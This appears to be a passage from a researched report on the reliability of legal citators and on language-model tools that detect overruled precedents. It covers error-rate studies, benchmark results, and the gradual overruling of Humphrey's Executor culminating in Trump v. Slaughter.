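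Hellyer showed his results to the three companies before publication and answered some of their criticisms in the article. An obvious objection is that one librarian's reading is a weak standard. He replied that the services contradict one another on almost 90% of the negative labels, so at least one service must be wrong in each of those conflicts, whether or not his own reading is right. He added that if nobody can settle such conflicts objectively, the labels are only opinions, although the companies present them as fact. This is a good answer to the claim that all three services are reliable, but the study still depends on Hellyer's judgment to establish which service is at fault in a given case. BCite's poor results probably account for much of the three-way disagreement, so the 85% figure overstates how often Shepard's and KeyCite differ from each other.

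Hellyer could examine only relationships that at least one service had flagged, so his failure rates leave out any negative treatments that all three missed, and nobody knows how many there are. If a service handled 200 of 300 known negative treatments correctly, its measured failure rate would be 33%. If all three services had missed another 50, its true failure rate would be 150 out of 350, or 43%.

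Hellyer's 33% failure rate for Shepard's is a share of relationships between cases, and one case may have dozens of them, so it does not mean that a third of overruled cases look safe. A service can miss a decision that distinguishes a case and still show the right color because a different decision has already triggered it. Most of the treatments were also mild. Among the 239 relationships that Demir and Canbaz used, "distinguished" was an acceptable label for 132 and "overruled" for six. All the cited cases came from one court in one month, more than thirty years before the test.

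### Different words and different lists

Two smaller studies from before Hellyer's help explain why citators disagree. To see how well the labels fit, Kirschenfeld compared the most negative citing decision that Shepard's and KeyCite each listed for 116 cases with negative treatment. The two services picked the same decision for 31 of the cases. They gave it the same label in twelve of those, always "distinguished by", and almost the same label in two more. Kirschenfeld read the remaining seventeen and judged whether each label fitted what the later court had written.

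Shepard's labels were accurate in eleven of the seventeen cases (64.7%) and KeyCite's in nine (52.9%). Both were wrong in two cases. One of KeyCite's errors concerned *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a 1974 Ninth Circuit decision that let some winning plaintiffs recover their legal fees. A year later, an Ohio federal court listed it among several decisions whose theory the Supreme Court had since rejected. KeyCite labeled the Ohio opinion "disagreed with by", which suggests only that one trial court disagreed. Shepard's used "questioned by", which is correct under its own definition.

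These percentages are not general error rates, because Kirschenfeld scored only cases in which the services had used different words and so left out those whose labels were most likely to be correct. He also had to write KeyCite's definitions himself. He accepts that seventeen cases cannot show which service is better. When he checked nineteen other cases on Shepard's alone, the label was accurate in fourteen.

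The colors also matched poorly. KeyCite had put a yellow flag on nearly all of the 116 cases. Shepard's marked 52 of the same cases red, 20 orange and 37 yellow, and showed no negative treatment for seven. Part of the difference was because Shepard's included some earlier or later rulings in the same lawsuit that KeyCite had not captured. The sample was also unusual, because it was drawn from cases that Bad Law Bot had flagged as negative but KeyCite had not marked red.

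Mart (2013), in *The Case for Curation*, examined an earlier step, gathering the citing decisions. Lawyers often want only the decisions that cite a case on a particular point, and both services let them search by headnote, a short summary of one legal point that the publisher attaches to an opinion. Mart and her team ran such searches for 90 cases, and the two services' results overlapped by about a third. Of everything Shepard's returned, 42% was relevant and missing from KeyCite's results, and the corresponding figure for KeyCite was 31%. Mart measured relevance rather than negative treatment, so her figures cannot be combined with Hellyer's, but they show that searching only one service can miss a large part of the case law on a point. She recommended using several sources.

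### Comparisons since 2018

Hellyer's figures describe the services as they were in 2018, and the companies have had eight years to improve them. No independent group appears to have repeated the test on the current versions. The newer comparisons come from companies that sell citators.

The largest comparison is LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026). In June 2026 the company searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" in cases from 2004 to 2024, took the first 1,000 cases that both services carried, and recorded the signal each service showed for each one.

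| Signal | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| Red: no longer good law | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Orange: validity questioned | 0.8% | Not used |
| Yellow: some negative treatment | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Green: positive treatment | 24.5% | Not used |
| Blue: later courts analyzed the case | 47.6% | Not used |
| No signal | 1.3% | 77.3% |

LexisNexis stresses the bottom row, where its product seems far more informative. Most of that gap comes from green and blue signals, which are not warnings. Shepard's put red, orange or yellow signals on 26.6% of the cases, and KeyCite put them on 22.7%. Elsewhere LexisNexis has advertised a similar gap as making Shepard's "3x more accurate", but the number of flags doesn't measure their accuracy.

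The company also reports that the two services identify reversed and overruled cases at nearly identical rates. This claim is more believable than the rest because it doesn't particularly favor the seller. But the published figures are only totals, 26 red cases on one service and 24 on the other, so readers can't tell whether both services flagged the same cases. Anywhere from two to fifty cases could have been marked red on only one service. The researchers also didn't report reading the opinions to see which signals were correct. The totals could be this similar if both services performed well, or if they disagreed in the way Kirschenfeld found.

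The other recent evidence comes from Filevine, a legal software company that launched a competing AI-built citator in September 2026. Its product manager searched Westlaw and Lexis for negative treatment of one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, in reported opinions. Westlaw listed 28 decisions and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. If that means 12 shared decisions out of 29 in all, Westlaw listed all but one of the decisions on Lexis, plus 16 others. One case chosen by a competitor cannot establish an error rate, and nobody reported checking whether those 16 were really negative. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) also asserts that the older services "routinely mischaracterize negative treatment", but it gives no figures from Filevine's own tests. According to TechBuzz News (2026), the company is building a benchmark that covers all fifty states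 and draws on Mart's and Hellyer's methods.

### What an AI system takes over from a citator

An AI agent that checks only a case's color-coded signal will repeat the citator's mistakes, whereas a lawyer who reads the later opinion may notice that "distinguished" should have been "overruled". More than three-quarters of the cases in LexisNexis' comparison had no KeyCite flag, which means only that the editors had recorded no negative treatment. Storing such a case as "good law" is unjustified, because a missing flag doesn't show that the case is still valid.

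Training a model on citator labels causes a less visible problem, because developers often test the model on labels from the same source. If 33 of a citator's 100 negative-treatment labels are wrong, a model that classifies every treatment correctly will score 67% against them. A model that reproduces the citator's mistakes can score 100%, so developers comparing the two scores would choose the worse model.

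Labeling errors could do the most damage for overrulings, which are the most important treatments and among the rarest, so a few bad labels can spoil a large share of the examples. One service mislabeled three of the four Supreme Court overrulings in Hellyer's sample, and a model trained on its labels would have learned to classify most of them as something milder.

Developers can reduce citator errors by comparing two services and sending every conflict to a person, or to a program that reads the opinions. This is an easy way to find labels that need checking, though it misses cases where both services make the same mistake. Developers should store each label they keep with the service's name, the date, and the passage in the later opinion that supports it, so that someone can correct the label and anything that depends on it.

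The alternative is to label the opinions again. Demir and Canbaz used Hellyer's corrected labels, rather than the companies' originals, to build a benchmark for language models. Free Law Project (2025), a nonprofit that publishes court opinions, is recruiting volunteers to read citing decisions and label how they treat earlier cases, for use in an open citator. New labels will contain mistakes too. In addition, 46 of the 239 relationships in Demir and Canbaz's benchmark have at least two acceptable labels, so a dataset that allows only one label per relationship will count some reasonable readings as errors.

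## Language models that read opinions for overrulings

US courts issue thousands of decisions a day, far more than volunteers could label by hand, so several groups are building citators in which a language model does most of the reading. Tests so far suggest that models usually recognize an overruling when given the few relevant sentences. They do worse when they must find those sentences in a full opinion, and they often confuse the milder kinds of negative treatment.

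### From an opinion to an updated record

A program that uses a language model to find overrulings works in stages, and a mistake at one stage usually causes errors in the later ones. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes how Free Law Project designed the early stages in 2025.

The program first looks for every reference to an earlier case. Software easily finds full citations such as "Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U. S. 436", which follow a fixed pattern. Later in the opinion, judges write "in Miranda" or "the Miranda case", or use *id.* (the source just cited) and *supra* (cited above). A program that found only full citations could miss the overruling, because judges have often switched to the short name by the time they announce it. Free Law Project's open-source tool Eyecite locates citations in these forms. Short names can still be ambiguous because many cases have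 similar names.

The program then extracts the six sentences before each reference and the six after it, and sends them to a language model. This is cheaper than sending the whole opinion, but it can leave out essential information. Demir and Canbaz found opinions in which only a footnote revealed how the court had treated the earlier case.

A Supreme Court decision may include a majority opinion, concurrences by judges who agree with the result but write separately, and dissents. A dissenting judge may accuse the majority of overruling a case that the majority says it is only distinguishing, so Free Law Project gives the model each opinion's type along with its text. It keeps the dissents because they can help explain a majority opinion that is vague about an earlier case.

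Searching for the word "overruled" isn't enough to classify how an opinion treats a cited case. In *Khan*, Justice O'Connor recounted how *GTE Sylvania* had overruled *Schwinn* twenty years earlier. A program that relied on a word search would find "overruled" next to *Schwinn* and wrongly credit *Khan* with the overruling. Free Law Project gives the model a definition of overruling and every form of the cited case's name. It has the model reason step by step, repeat the name during its analysis to avoid drifting to a similar case, and rate its own confidence.

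The program should next check whether the court had the power to overrule the case, using rules like those of Di Florio and colleagues. This doesn't require a language model. Without this check, a program might have recorded an overruling when the Ohio district court in *Harding* declared *Chevron*-era decisions "no longer good law". Free Law Project left both this check and following a single dispute through its appeals for a later version.

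Finally, the program records the new treatment with the supporting passage and recalculates the status of every case that depends on it.

### Free Law Project's test

Free Law Project first tested whether a model could tell when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. The team took 149 overruled opinions from a list on Congress.gov and added a random sample of opinions that no court had overruled. This gave them about 1,000 records, with 15 overruled opinions for every 100 others. They tried a wide range of models from 2024 and early 2025.

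Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall. It was the only model with recall above 90% and an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a single number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Gao reports these thresholds rather than exact scores, but we can use them to estimate Sonnet's precision. Only Mistral Large had precision above 80%, so Sonnet's must have been around 70% to 80%, which means about a quarter of the opinions it flagged had not been overruled.

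That is a good result for models that are now old, and the method was cheap. But the test was easier than tracking precedent in general. The Supreme Court can always overrule itself, so the program never had to check whether a court had the power to overrule a decision. It also had to recognize only one kind of treatment, overruling.

### Why rare overrulings cause so many false alarms

The ratio of 15 to 100, which Gao calls realistic, is probably far too high for a program that reads every new opinion. By September 2025, volunteers for the project's newer benchmark had read more than 7,600 citations in about 180 Supreme Court cases, according to Gao's *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (2025). That is around 42 citations per case. Most opinions overrule nothing, and even one that overrules a precedent probably cites dozens of others that it does not overrule.

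The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a program that finds 90% of overrulings and wrongly flags 5% of all other citations. On Free Law Project's mix of records, such a program would have an F1 score of about 81%, close to Sonnet's.

| | 15 in 115 citations are overrulings | 1 in 1,000 citations is an overruling |
|---|---|---|
| Citations checked | 1,150 | 100,000 |
| Real overrulings | 150 | 100 |
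| Overrulings found (90%) | 135 | 90 |
| False alarms (5% of the rest) | 50 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 73% | 1.8% |

The program is equally good in both columns. If *b* is the share of citations that are overrulings, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber the real overrulings unless *f* is tiny too. To keep its precision at 73% in the right-hand column, the program could mistakenly flag only about one in 3,000 ordinary citations. A test with 1,000 records is too small to show whether its error rate is that low.

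A district court cannot overrule a court of appeals, so the program can first exclude every citation in which the citing court ranks below the cited one. If this removed three-quarters of the citations and no overrulings, precision in the right-hand column would rise to almost 7%.

Developers can also have a person or a stronger model read only the passages that the first model flags. In the example, that would be about 5,100 instead of 100,000. Recall then matters more than precision, because nobody reads the passages that the first model doesn't flag. Some companies plan to keep people in this role. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reported in September 2026 that Legora, a Swedish legal AI company, was hiring a team of attorney-editors as it prepared its own citator.

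### A single sentence and a full opinion

Older tests of overruling detection used much less text. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tests, includes a task in which a model reads a short excerpt, such as a single sentence, and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. The task came from an earlier study of BERT, a much smaller language model.

This task is easier than finding overrulings in practice because someone has already picked out the important sentence. The model doesn't have to name the overruled case, tell a majority from a dissent, or check the court's power to overrule. Even so, at least one company, the legal AI startup Paxton, has offered a result of this kind as evidence that its whole citator works. It reported 94% accuracy on 2,400 examples and said its product needed no human editors, according to LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton*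 (2024). Newer models score well on LegalBench as a whole, with the best at 88.6% by October 2026 according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, but that figure averages many unrelated tasks.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text instead. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from an official list, in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier case. The median overruling opinion, with its concurrences and dissents, ran to 17,607 words. Each model had three tasks:

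- It had to name the case or cases that the opinion overruled.
- It had to say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, answering "true", "false" or "unknown". The right answer was always "true".
- It had to answer the same question with the two cases swapped. The right answer was always "false", because a case cannot overrule a later one.

| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the swapped version |
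|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Even the best models failed to name the right cases about a quarter of the time, although the text they were given contained the answer. Some answers were incomplete, and Zhang and colleagues gave no credit for these. For example, one model named only one of the two precedents that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. Other answers named a case that the opinion merely mentioned or, occasionally, one that it did not cite at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, had overruled a case from 1925, but it usually rejected impossible dates when asked about them directly.

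GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in different ways when asked to confirm an overruling. GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" for 55 of the 236 pairs and "unknown" for three. Gemini answered "unknown" for 131 pairs but was right on 100 of the other 105. Gemini's "unknown" answers could be useful in a citator with human reviewers, because the program can send those pairs to a person. It has no similar way to catch GPT-5's wrong "false" answers.

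Performance was also weaker on older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82% of pairs from 1954 onward, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language, different citation habits and mostly modern training data. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so Gemini's smaller decline, from 75% to 65%, could be chance, but GPT-5's is harder to attribute to chance. Weaker performance on older cases matters because old precedents remain binding until a court overrules them.

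**The test itself may have caused the near-zero scores.** Qwen3 confirmed only 1% of the overrulings. Always answering "true" would have scored 100%, and choosing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, so poor reading alone doesn't explain the result. Either Qwen3 was biased against answering "true", or the scoring program was failing to register that answer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the many "unknown" answers to models recognizing their own uncertainty. That may be part of the explanation, since the question offered "unknown" as an option. But Qwen3 did just as badly when asked to name the overruled case, a question without that option. The models also had to answer in a fixed machine-readable format, which some models handle badly. A rerun with free-form answers would show how much the format mattered.

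Comparing this result with Free Law Project's also suggests that understanding the word "overrule" is not the main difficulty. Both tests drew on official lists of Supreme Court overrulings. In Free Law Project's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, found more than 90% of them when it only had to judge a short passage about a case that the program had already named. Testing one model separately on the short passages and the full opinions would distinguish the effect of length from differences between models.

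The confirmation task is also a poor measure of false alarms, because every pair was a real overruling. A better test would include pairs in which the later opinion criticized, limited or distinguished the earlier case without overruling it.

### Choosing among similar labels

Most negative treatment falls short of overruling, and a useful citator has to recognize this kind of treatment too. Demir and Canbaz tested four models on their 239 citing relationships and graded the answers against Hellyer's corrected labels. The models chose from 16 detailed labels, such as "criticized by" and "declined to extend by", or from five broad groups. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label Hellyer considered acceptable.

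Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad groups, with 79% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 68%. But a program that always chose the group "limited or distinguished" would score 65% on the broad groups, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships.

The more important figure is for the "invalidated" group, which includes overruled and reversed cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of these 30 cases (70%), with a precision of 84%. It found only 55% of the relationships in the "criticized or questioned" group. On the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini recognized none of the nine cases that a later court had "questioned".

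GPT-5-mini found only two of the six relationships in which a court itself overruled the earlier case. It found 13 of the 18 in which a court reported that another court had done so, with no false alarms. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a judge who reports an overruling usually does so in one plain phrase. A citator that misses an overruling may therefore catch it when a later court mentions it, though its record will be wrong until then.

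Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, although calling an overruled case "neutral" is far more dangerous than calling it "criticized". Demir and Canbaz therefore gave each broad group a severity score *s*, with 1 for a neutral citation, 2 for an opinion that notes a conflict between authorities, 3 for one that limits or distinguishes the earlier case, 4 for one that criticizes or questions it, and 5 for an invalidated case.

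Their Average Severity Error is the average gap between the score of the model's answer and the score of the correct one. For *n* relationships, this corresponds to

Average Severity Error = (1/*n*) × Σ |*s*(model's answer) − *s*(correct answer)|.

Labeling an overruling "distinguished" adds two points to the sum, and labeling it "neutral" adds four. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error on the broad groups, at 0.39. If its correct answers all counted as zero, its wrong answers were off by about 1.9 points on average, so they were not mostly near misses.

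The measure is better than accuracy, but it penalizes errors in both directions equally. The penalty is two points whether a model calls a distinguished case "invalidated" or an invalidated case "distinguished". The second mistake is usually worse for an agent about to rely on the case, so a developer could give errors in that direction a larger weight.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what the models read. Its description of the experiment says they read only the paragraphs discussing the earlier case, but its discussion of limitations says they read the full opinion. If they read only those paragraphs, the scores don't measure how well the models can find them in a full opinion.

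Some of the errors are debatable. In one bankruptcy case, the court complained that an earlier rule led to inequitable results and refused to follow it. The model labeled this "criticized or questioned", but the recorded label was "not followed", which belongs to a different group. In another case, the model interpreted the court as narrowing a precedent when the court was correcting one party's exaggerated reading of it.

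Research on French law suggests that models have particular trouble with passages that divide experts. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested whether models could recognize that a court was applying an article of the Civil Code without citing it. For all ten models, most false alarms were on passages that the human annotators had disagreed about. An overall accuracy figure can hide this pattern. As Gao explains, two experts read each citation in Free Law Project's new benchmark, and a third breaks ties. If the experts still cannot agree, they label the treatment "ambiguous", so the disagreement stays visible.

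### What newer models can do

The models in all these overruling tests date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models, but newer studies have tested related skills.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real citations to test whether models detect when a cited case doesn't support the sentence citing it. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, models caught the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number within the same case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

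Models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic. A citator with the same weakness could detect that a later opinion discusses *Chevron* but misidentify which part it affects. Telling models to check the cited page helped, but they then rejected more valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected just 4% of valid citations in court opinions, but it caught only 37% of the wrong pages.

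*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, all released between February and June 2026, on tasks closer to a lawyer's work. The models had to answer 413 research questions, using tools for searching the web and CourtListener. In 66 of the questions, the answer depended on whether a rule was still good law. On average, the models answered 28.7% of those fully correctly, about the same share as for the whole set.

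To pass, an answer had to meet every requirement that the attorneys had set, about nine per question, and cite valid sources. A model could correctly report that a case had been overruled and still fail by omitting a statute, so the 71% of answers that failed did not necessarily get the status of the rule wrong. Still, the result shows that newer models with search tools seldom produce a complete and correct answer to such questions. The pass rate was lower, at 20.4%, on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict.

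Tests of AI-written briefs support the same conclusion. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These errors are hard to notice because the cases are real.

### Citators that check one passage

A signal for a whole case may not show which part of it a later court rejected. Filevine's new citator tries to solve this by checking individual passages. A lawyer highlights the passage they want to rely on, and the program looks for later decisions that have undercut it (Ambrogi, 2026, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*). In principle, a lawyer could highlight *Chevron*'s Clean Air Act holding and its two-step test separately and get a different answer for each.

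The program runs two searches. One follows citations from case to case, as an ordinary citator does. The other looks for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite the highlighted case. Language models then read the likely candidates and write a report that rates the severity of each conflict. A report can take tens of thousands of language model calls, according to TechBuzz News.

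Filevine's tests of the citator have been small and internal. The company collected cases in which a later court had explicitly found that one earlier opinion overruled another. Filevine's program found roughly 94% of the overrulings that Westlaw and Lexis agreed about. The company says the program found 99% to 100% of those in which the overruling opinion never mentioned the case it overruled.

Surprisingly, the program did better on the cases that should be harder, though the sample may have been too small for the difference to mean much. A later judge had also noticed and described each of these conflicts, so the sample excludes any that the courts have yet to notice. More importantly, Filevine reported recall without precision. A program that searches millions of opinions for conflicting reasoning has many chances to raise a false alarm, so the base-rate problem could be severe.

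Filevine has also evaluated a companion tool that checks briefs for invented or misdescribed cases, and it showed a journalist the results before publishing them. The company ran the tool on briefs from 68 disputes in which judges had already identified suspected AI errors. The tool flagged 38% of the 2,073 citations for a lawyer to review and marked 8% as severe, Legal Tech Monitor reports. It caught the defects the judges had pointed out. But all the briefs were already under suspicion, and the reported figures don't show how many flags were mistaken. The evaluation also doesn't measure how well the citator finds overrulings.

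Checking a single passage creates a new risk that a lawyer will confirm one holding in a long opinion and never learn that a higher court reversed the case on another issue. Filevine's product manager acknowledged this risk. Its chief executive thought that highlighting the whole opinion or asking directly would probably reveal the reversal, but said the company had not tested this. The collection currently lacks statutes and regulations, so the program cannot check whether an agency has amended the regulation behind a *Chevron*-era holding.

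Free Law Project intends to make its benchmark public, so outsiders could use it to compare Filevine's citator with its rivals. In *Our 2025 Director's Letter*, the nonprofit also promised to launch its own citator in 2026. In mid-November, Hicks wrote that the team was still building it and testing it against the benchmark, and advised readers to use a commercial citator until it was ready.

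## Implied overruling and gradual change in doctrine

A citator can show only what later judges write about a case, which sometimes doesn't settle whether the case is still good law. Judges may narrow a precedent for decades, or reject its reasoning in cases about something else, without declaring it overruled. An *implied overruling* is a later decision that is inconsistent with a precedent but does not expressly overrule it. *Doctrinal drift* is a slower change in what a rule means in practice, with no single decision marking it.

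### The long decline of *Humphrey's Executor*

When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired Commissioner William Humphrey without giving any such cause. Humphrey died soon afterward, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay.

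In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that President Roosevelt could not remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Nine years earlier, in *Myers*, it had held that the President could remove executive officers at will. The Court said the FTC was different because it did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and exercised no executive power. Lower courts then had to enforce the commissioners' protection from removal, and they applied the same reasoning to other agencies run by boards.

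Later cases undermined the reasoning of *Humphrey's*, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court treated suing lawbreakers as an executive task in 1976, and writing regulations as one in 1983. In a footnote in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it conceded that the FTC's powers, even those it held in 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree". Lower courts still had to follow *Humphrey's*, because the three cases did not concern the removal of FTC commissioners and the footnote was dictum.

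The Court then began refusing to extend the precedent. In 2010 it rejected an arrangement with two layers of protection from removal inside one agency. In *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected such protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Lower courts now had to strike down similar arrangements while still upholding the FTC's.

By this time judges disagreed about what *Humphrey's* covered. Some thought it protected every agency run by a board, some only boards balanced between the two political parties, and some only agencies much like the FTC of 1935. The precedent was binding under every reading, but the number of agencies it protected varied greatly, so a tracker needs to record a precedent's scope as well as its status.

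### Who may declare a precedent dead

Two Supreme Court decisions explain why lower courts did not drop *Humphrey's*. In the first, *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), an appeals court had refused to follow a 1953 precedent on arbitration because later cases seemed to have made it obsolete. The Supreme Court agreed that the precedent was wrong and overruled it, but criticized the appeals court for not leaving that step to the Supreme Court. A lower court must follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly controls a case, even if other decisions have rejected the precedent's reasoning.

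In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the Court added that lower courts should not conclude that its newer cases have overruled an older one by implication. It applied the same principle a few months later in *Khan*, when it approved of the Seventh Circuit's decision to follow *Albrecht* even though the Seventh Circuit had criticized that case.

This rule makes one part of a program's task easier, because lower courts must treat a Supreme Court precedent as binding, however weak it looks, until the Supreme Court itself overrules it. The program still has to judge whether the precedent directly controls the new case, which was the difficulty with *Humphrey's*. It also has to look for implied overrulings of circuit precedents, because the rule protects only Supreme Court precedents. An appeals panel can generally stop following an earlier panel's decision once a Supreme Court ruling clearly contradicts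 it.

### The emergency orders of 2025

In early 2025 President Trump began firing members of independent agencies without claiming that they had neglected their duties. Trial judges reinstated several of them, including Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board. The full D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Wilcox's reinstatement because the Supreme Court had repeatedly said that *Humphrey's Executor* was still precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

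On May 22, the Supreme Court temporarily let the firings stand, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Wilcox*. It granted a *stay*, which suspends a lower court's ruling during the appeal. The Court thought the government was likely to show that the labor board exercised considerable executive power. It also thought that keeping a fired official in office would harm the government more than being wrongly kept out would harm the official.

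A Maryland trial judge nevertheless reinstated three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in June. The Supreme Court stayed that ruling on July 23 in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) and called the case "squarely controlled" by *Wilcox*. The Court wrote that its interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but should guide how courts use their discretion "in like cases".

Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in August, in the Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). In an earlier emergency order, the Court had indicated that suits over canceled federal grants probably belonged in a specialized court, the Court of Federal Claims. A Massachusetts trial judge decided such a suit anyway and cited the dissents from that order as persuasive authority. Gorsuch called this an error, writing that the reasoning in an interim decision binds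 lower courts and that even a "probabilistic" holding, a conclusion about who is likely to win, must inform similar cases. Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined this opinion, so it is not a holding of the Court. But a majority stayed the part of the judgment about grants, relying on the same earlier order.

Justice Kagan made the main objection to giving emergency orders weight as precedent in her *Boyle* dissent. The Court issues them quickly, with little briefing and usually no oral argument. *Boyle* rested entirely on *Wilcox*, which had one sentence hinting at the merits and two on the balance of harms. In *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, the law professor Steve Vladeck also describes a serious flaw in the Court's logic. An order with so little reasoning gives a lower court, or a program, little help in deciding which cases are "like" it.

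Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had fired from the FTC in March, had the strongest claim because she held the same office as Humphrey. A trial judge reinstated her, and on September 2 the D.C. Circuit again refused a stay because a Supreme Court precedent was directly on point. The Supreme Court granted the stay on September 22 (Ballotpedia, *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025*) and agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's*.

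The Supreme Court disagreed with the D.C. Circuit about the stay even though the D.C. Circuit had read the precedent correctly. A stay depends partly on who is likely to win the appeal. A lower court has to decide that under existing precedent, but the Supreme Court can also consider whether it is likely to change the precedent. This difference remains after *Boyle*, which governs how lower courts weigh the harms while a case is pending. *Agostini* still governs whether the firing was lawful.

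### "Likely to fall" and "has fallen"

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." From that day, lower courts had to treat FTC commissioners' protection from removal as unconstitutional.

In the preceding autumn, *Humphrey's* still governed whether a President could lawfully fire an FTC commissioner, but a fired commissioner could not expect to return to work during the appeal. A tracker with a single "good law" field could not have recorded both facts satisfactorily. Two fields solve the problem, one for what lower courts must do now and another for signs that this may change.

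| Date | What lower courts had to do about the FTC's protection | Signs that *Humphrey's* might fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Enforce it | Tension with *Myers* |
| 1988 | Enforce it | The footnote in *Morrison* |
| 2020 | Enforce it | *Seila Law* refused to extend the case |
| July 2025 | Treat it as valid, but follow *Wilcox* and *Boyle* on reinstatement during an appeal if the case was alike | Two stays against similar agencies |
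| September 22, 2025 | Treat it as valid, but leave Slaughter out of office during the appeal | The Court agreed to reconsider the case |
| June 29, 2026 | Treat it as unconstitutional | The Court overruled the case |

Mixing up the two fields would have caused errors lasting years. Dissenting in *Morrison* in 1988, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the majority had consigned *Humphrey's* to the "dustbin". A program that treated his remark as the case's status would have been wrong for 38 years. Kagan wrote in July 2025 that the majority had "all but overturned" the case, which was a good forecast but would have been eleven months early as a status entry.

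Even the justices disagreed about how to label the older cases. Roberts treated *Morrison* as proof that *Humphrey's* had failed its own test, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, said that *Morrison* had "applied and expanded" it. Annotators asked to mark *Morrison* as positive or negative treatment of *Humphrey's* could reasonably give either answer.

A forecast based on the weakening of *Humphrey's* might also have been too broad, predicting the end of every similar removal protection. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the Fed's distinct history. The Congressional Research Service notes that dozens of other agencies have protections similar to the FTC's, which *Slaughter* puts in doubt but does not directly address. A tracker should therefore list those protections as "likely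 to fall".

Roberts also kept one proposition, that an agency exercising no executive power need not be under the President's control. The overruling is therefore partial, at least formally. The sentence announcing it begins with "if", so a detector that discards conditional statements as hypothetical would miss the overruling.

### Cases that rest on an overruled case

After the Supreme Court overrules a precedent, other decisions that relied on it may also be unsafe to cite. Suppose that in 1990 an appeals court cited *Humphrey's* to protect the members of a small board. *Slaughter* does not mention that decision, so an ordinary citator has no negative citation to report. The decision's page may show no warning until another court addresses it.

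Thomson Reuters sells a tool for detecting implied overruling, launched in 2018. *Westlaw Edge AI Features Demo* (2019) explains that the tool uses machine learning to find points of law that an overruling may have undermined in cases with no direct citation link to it. It draws on the text of the opinion and on editorial notes that the company has built up over more than a century. An orange icon appears beside an affected case, and orange brackets mark the paragraphs most at risk, according to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk*.

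Following citations alone would not be enough. A judge may cite an overruled case only for historical background, which does not weaken the judge's own holding, while another opinion may depend on the same discredited point without citing the overruled case. *Are You Sure You're Relying on the Most Accurate Law?*, the company's sponsored article in the ABA Journal, describes training models to separate cases whose point of law is probably invalid from cases that discuss the same point but remain valid. It reports warnings on tens of thousands of cases. All these accounts come from the seller and do not establish how often the warnings are right.

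*Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*'s method but expressly left in place the holdings of earlier cases that relied on it. A program that automatically flagged every decision relying on *Chevron* would mark thousands of cases, including those whose holdings still stand. An orange icon on such a case is a useful prompt to read the opinion, but an AI agent should not take it to mean "no longer good law".

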